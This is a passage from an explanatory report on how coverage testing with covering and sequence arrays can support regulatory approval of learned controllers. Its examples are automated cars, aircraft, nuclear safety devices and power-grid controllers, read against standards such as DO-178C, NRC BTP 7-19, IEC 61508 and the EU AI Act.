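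The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the drafting group's co-chair, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must describe how its chosen scenarios cover the "reasonably foreseeable" situations the vehicle will meet. Guidance that the European Commission proposed in April would encourage manufacturers to justify both the scenarios and their number, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) notes that the revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

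A covering suite gives a manufacturer a reasonable answer to that request. The number of tests follows from the list of conditions and the chosen coverage strength, so an assessor can check it. The suite also includes combinations that the manufacturer could hardly call unforeseeable, such as a cut-in followed by sudden braking when it has listed both as foreseeable.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, set the parameters that manufacturers and authorities must use for the relevant traffic scenarios. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to raise its coverage by leaving out a parameter that is hard to cover, at least for the scenarios in the rules.

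### Why aircraft code coverage doesn't carry over

DO-178C, a standard that regulators accept for conventional flight software, requires the modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) described earlier if a software failure could be catastrophic. Engineers write tests from the requirements, not just to reach this coverage, and then measure which conditions in the code the tests exercised. A gap means there is a missing test, a missing requirement, or unneeded code.

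None of this works for a trained network. The only decision in its code may be the one that turns negative totals into zero. A network with 300 neurons makes that decision 300 times for a single input, so one test will probably cover both outcomes. The same network with random weights would also score 100%. The result of training is in the weights, and no engineer can trace a single weight to a requirement. The earlier criterion that treats neurons as conditions is not so easily satisfied, but it doesn't make the weights traceable either.

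In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency instead proposes "learning assurance". The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate and shows that the training and test data cover them. The developer then estimates how well the model will perform on new data, checks that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output, and repeats the tests after transferring the model to the aircraft's computer.

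This applies coverage to the data instead of the code, so it can be informative about a network. For example, a covering array could help to check that the data include every pair of altitude band and closing speed. But if the records are checked one at a time, the data can still lack a particular sequence. In one of the collision-avoidance failures described earlier, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, although each position on its own was unremarkable. The 2024 guidance also covers only AI that assists people or works alongside them, and it leaves reinforcement learning for later.

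### Where an assessor should push

In a safety case, a coverage figure can support the claim that the manufacturer tested every combination or ordering of a given number of items from a stated list. This is useful because an assessor can recompute the figure from the test logs. The figure doesn't support a claim about the accident rate, which needs random tests or a great deal of driving.

The best place to start when reviewing a coverage claim is with the combinations the manufacturer excluded. The ComOpT experiment found no head-on collisions, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simulated map having no roads where Apollo was allowed to overtake in the oncoming lane. A safety case that reported only "full coverage, no head-on collisions" would leave out that explanation. Every excluded combination makes full coverage easier to reach, so each exclusion needs a justification other than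 that drivers are told to avoid it.

She should then ask for the coverage strength and the oracle. "100% coverage" could mean four trials or several thousand, and the stunt study shows that a loose scoring rule can make the worst settings look best. If the tests used interactive traffic, she also needs to know how many of the requested events happened.

The most informative check is to run new tests inside the combinations that the manufacturer has already marked as covered. SAE, an engineering standards body, has proposed that an approval authority should be able to name missing scenarios, ask for more evidence and vary the manufacturer's tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026). Suppose the assessor draws 60 runs at random from the covered combinations, with new speeds and gaps. If all 60 pass, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about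 5% on the share of failing runs, which is a modest result for a car. If one fails, the manufacturer was wrong to treat that combination as a single case, and the assessor has reason to doubt the other combinations marked as covered.

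## How far can coverage support approval of infrastructure controllers?

US nuclear guidance treats a digital safety device as fully tested only if the tests include every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of them. Very few devices are simple enough to test this way, and a learned controller for a power grid is far too complex. Its maker has to argue for approval based on a much smaller set of tests, and the strength of that argument depends partly on what else protects the grid.

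### The nuclear condition

A nuclear plant has several copies of each important safety system, so that one broken part can't disable the protection. If all the copies run the same software, however, a hidden design fault can make them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is guidance for the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who judge whether an applicant has dealt with this danger. An applicant can remove it from further consideration by testing, but the tests must include:

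- every possible combination and every possible sequence of inputs
- for analog inputs, every combination over the whole operating range, and values above and below it
- every path through the device's logic
- every transition between its modes of operation

The tester must compare all outputs with results fixed in advance, and the tested device must accurately represent the one the plant installs. Unused inputs are exempt if the system can force them into a safe state.

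An older version required every possible sequence of device states rather than of inputs. No device that keeps running could meet either version, read literally, because a tester can always make a sequence one step longer. The applicant would need a reason to stop testing longer sequences, such as proof that the device has no memory or only a few known states.

Suppose a device receives on–off signals from four sensors and shuts down a reactor if at least two are on. It has 16 input combinations. If it has no memory, 16 tests are enough, though a cautious reviewer could test every possible pair of consecutive combinations in 257 steps. The NRC accepts that only a few systems with relatively simple designs can be fully tested, and a voting device like this may be one of them.

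Other devices can still be approved if the applicant combines different designs that are unlikely to share a fault, provides an independent backup, or shows that the plant could tolerate the failure. The guidance also allows other approaches if the applicant justifies them, and a covering suite would probably have to be submitted as one of these.

A plant's safety system can also do harm by acting when nothing is wrong. The NRC warns that such an action may occur only when a particular set of signals is present. Such a set is a trigger in the sense used here. A partial start of the emergency cooling, combined with a false report that it worked, may take operators longer to sort out than a complete failure to start. The oracle therefore has to count unwanted and incomplete actions as failures too.

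### Covering arrays on a pressure sensor

In *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for Software*, a study for Idaho National Laboratory, Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) looked for a workable substitute for the nuclear condition, which they say has never proved practical. They tested a digital pressure sensor similar to those a plant might install, running code that had been used for years in a drone's autopilot.

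The team chose a few values for each input, including extremes and typical readings, and built covering arrays of increasing strength. They used the arrays to test a function that converts raw readings into a pressure and a Kalman filter, which smooths successive readings to reduce noise.

| Strength | Pressure calculation: tests | Failed | Kalman filter: tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0 | 48 | 6 |
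| 3 | 76 | 0 | 316 | 40 |
| 4 | 285 | 0 | 1,608 | 219 |
| 5 | 870 | 0 | 7,776 | 1,921 |
| 6 | 2,411 | 0 | – | – |

There were 13,411 tests in all, although the printed total of 9,748 includes only the filter's tests. Each test took about 0.4 seconds on the real device. The raw pressure and temperature readings can each take 16,777,216 values, so testing every pair at this speed would take about 3.6 million years.

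The project found three defects. Two of them were missing checks in the filter, for division by zero and for numbers too large for the computer's format. The two-way tests exposed both, and the failures at higher strengths had the same two causes. This is good evidence that failures in this function depend on only a few inputs, because the five-way suite ran all 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of the six values chosen for each of the filter's five inputs. Two inputs can be enough to cause an overflow because the filter begins by adding two of them, and if both have the largest possible value, the sum overflows whatever the other three are.

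This result is weaker evidence for covering arrays. About a quarter of the 7,776 combinations failed, so ten tests picked at random would have had a 94% chance of including at least one failure. Many of the failing tests also used extreme values that a working filter would hardly ever produce. Elks and colleagues say the consequences are hard to judge without knowing the larger system.

The third defect was that the pressure calculation accepted raw readings above the sensor's maximum. It still passed every test, presumably because the oracle applied the same formula to the invalid readings and got the same answers. The team noticed the defect because they had expected those tests to fail, and they would have missed it if they had looked only at the number of passes.

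The two-way tests also reached 100% on every code-coverage measure the team used, including modified condition/decision coverage. This means very little for the filter, because its code has no branches, so any single test would have scored 100%.

The team gave much less attention to the order of inputs. They ran a scripted series of steps, ten milliseconds apart, and confirmed that the software called its functions in the right order. They described sequence covering arrays as relevant to nuclear plants but didn't use one here. The filter carries values from one reading to the next, but the team set those values directly and tested a single step. A tester could set a recurrent network's hidden state directly too, but many of those states might never occur in use.

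Elks and colleagues call their results preliminary but see "strong potential" in the method. They hadn't tested the operating system or any of the roughly 42 versions of the code in which they had deliberately planted faults. Five years later, the nuclear guidance still asked for every combination and sequence to be tested.

### Which controllers act on their own?

Some learned controllers already operate industrial equipment directly. In 2018, Google announced that one was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it chose new settings, which the local control system checked against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had run a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days.

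Power and water utilities seem to have been more cautious. They mostly use learned models to forecast demand or water quality and to give operators recommendations, and they have largely limited direct control by these models to simulators and trials.

An operator's approval is a safeguard against a single absurd action, but a weaker one against a bad sequence, because each switching action can look sensible on its own while the series leaves the grid with no spare capacity. If operators approve actions one at a time, the tests should include the whole series and assume the operator accepts each recommendation. Otherwise the tester is relying on the operator to notice a problem that the tester hasn't checked for.

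### A grid with 59 lines

Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE, and its simulated grids have become a common benchmark for learned control. One grid from the 2020 competition has 36 substations and 59 power lines. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them. Every five simulated minutes, the controller can switch lines on or off, or change how they connect inside a substation, to keep power flows within limits. A simulated opponent disconnects lines without warning.

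The nuclear condition cannot be met in practice here. If each line is either on or off, there are 2⁵⁹ combinations, or about 580 million billion, and a simulator that tested a million a second would need about 18,000 years. There are also too many sequences to test. A controller that switches one line at each step has 59¹⁰ possible sequences over ten steps, or about 510 million billion, and ten steps cover less than an hour of operation. These counts leave out the substations, which allow tens of thousands of further actions, and the power flows, which vary continuously.

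An ordinary covering array needs only ten tests to cover every pair of settings of the 59 lines, by the formula given earlier for on–off parameters. It needs so few because each test combines many outages that would never occur together. About half the lines would be off in a typical test, and the grid would collapse before the controller could do anything useful.

A better suite would disconnect only a few lines at a time. There are 59 × 58 = 3,422 ways to lose two lines in a particular order, and 195,054 ways to lose three. If a run takes one second, the tester can try all the pairs in under an hour and all the triples in a little over two days. For this benchmark, a fast simulator is therefore enough to test short orders of simultaneous outages, without a specially designed array. A national grid with 5,000 lines would take far longer to test, because it has about 25 million ordered pairs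 and 125 billion ordered triples.

Sequence covering arrays are useful if each line returns to service before the next one fails. One run can then include all 59 outages, and two runs, one the reverse of the other, cover every pair in both orders. Seventeen runs are enough to cover every ordering of any three outages, since the tester can delete 21 events from the eighty-event suite mentioned earlier. Unlike single-outage tests, these runs can test how the controller handles an outage on a grid it has already changed. The controller rearranges the grid in response to the first outage, and it may not undo the change when the line returns.

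The tester has to repeat the suite of outage sequences under different levels of demand and generation, because the same two failures may be harmless on a mild night and cause a blackout on a freezing evening. Grid operators already plan for the loss of any single large component, so they would know how to question a maker's results for every ordered pair of outages under stated levels of demand.

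### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure gets too high. For a function that operates continuously or often, the lowest of its four safety integrity levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing these rates by testing alone would take about 34 failure-free years for the lowest level and 34,000 for the highest.

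The standard recommends development and testing methods for each level instead of requiring software to be tested for that long. These methods include the kinds of code coverage that Elks and colleagues measured, but code coverage is as uninformative for a trained network here as it is under the aircraft standard. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and advises against it at every level except the lowest.

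ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can deal with them. A learned network in a safety function would usually need evidence beyond what those standards require. The report contains guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. The two bodies have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

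The simplest way to meet these standards is to keep the learned controller out of the safety function and have separate conventional equipment protect the plant, much like the runtime limits described earlier. The controller's behaviour still affects how often that equipment must act. IEC 61508 sets separate targets for safety functions that are needed no more than once a year. If a learned controller pushed a boiler to its pressure limit every month, those targets would no longer apply, even if the relief system worked every time. A test suite for such a controller should therefore count how often the protection acts as well as how often harm results.

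*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The risks listed include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes.

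Because of drift, a test suite that the controller has passed can go out of date even if nobody changes the controller. As a pump wears or a pipe narrows, the same command has a different effect, and the test simulator no longer matches the plant. The operator needs to compare the simulator with the plant regularly and rerun the suite when they diverge.

The list of events should include bypasses of safety protections. Suppose a technician switches off a tank's overflow protection for maintenance, the level sensor then freezes, and the learned controller keeps filling the tank. Had the protection been on, it would have stopped the pump. A suite that includes "protection off" and "protection on" as events would run this dangerous sequence, which a tester would miss by assuming the protection is always available.

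### Which date in the AI Act applies?

The EU's AI Act classes infrastructure controllers as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The duties for these controllers start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement in 2026. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product laws. Lifts and many medical devices are examples of such products. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, and the EU has to add the Act's requirements to those laws separately.

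The Act doesn't always make clear what counts as a safety component. Its definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to include a learned grid controller. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure and aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that reading, a neural network that monitors the pressure is high-risk, but one that runs the pumps might not be. A company could use this to argue that the duties don't apply to its pump controller, though the argument would be weak if a bad pumping decision could burst a main.

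The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them, design them for human oversight, and make them robust against errors and faults. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans for robustness. A developer could choose coverage of ordered outages as one of its test measures, and would then set the coverage strength and the list of events itself.

For infrastructure, the developer also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a weak list of events could pass without any outside review before the system goes into service. The water or power company that buys the controller is in the best position to object, since its operators know which faults follow one another in practice. It could make the event list part of the contract and ask for the traces as well as the coverage figure.

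Systems on the market before the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining on a new season's data might or might not count as such a change, so a buyer who wants the test suite rerun after each retraining should require that in the contract too.
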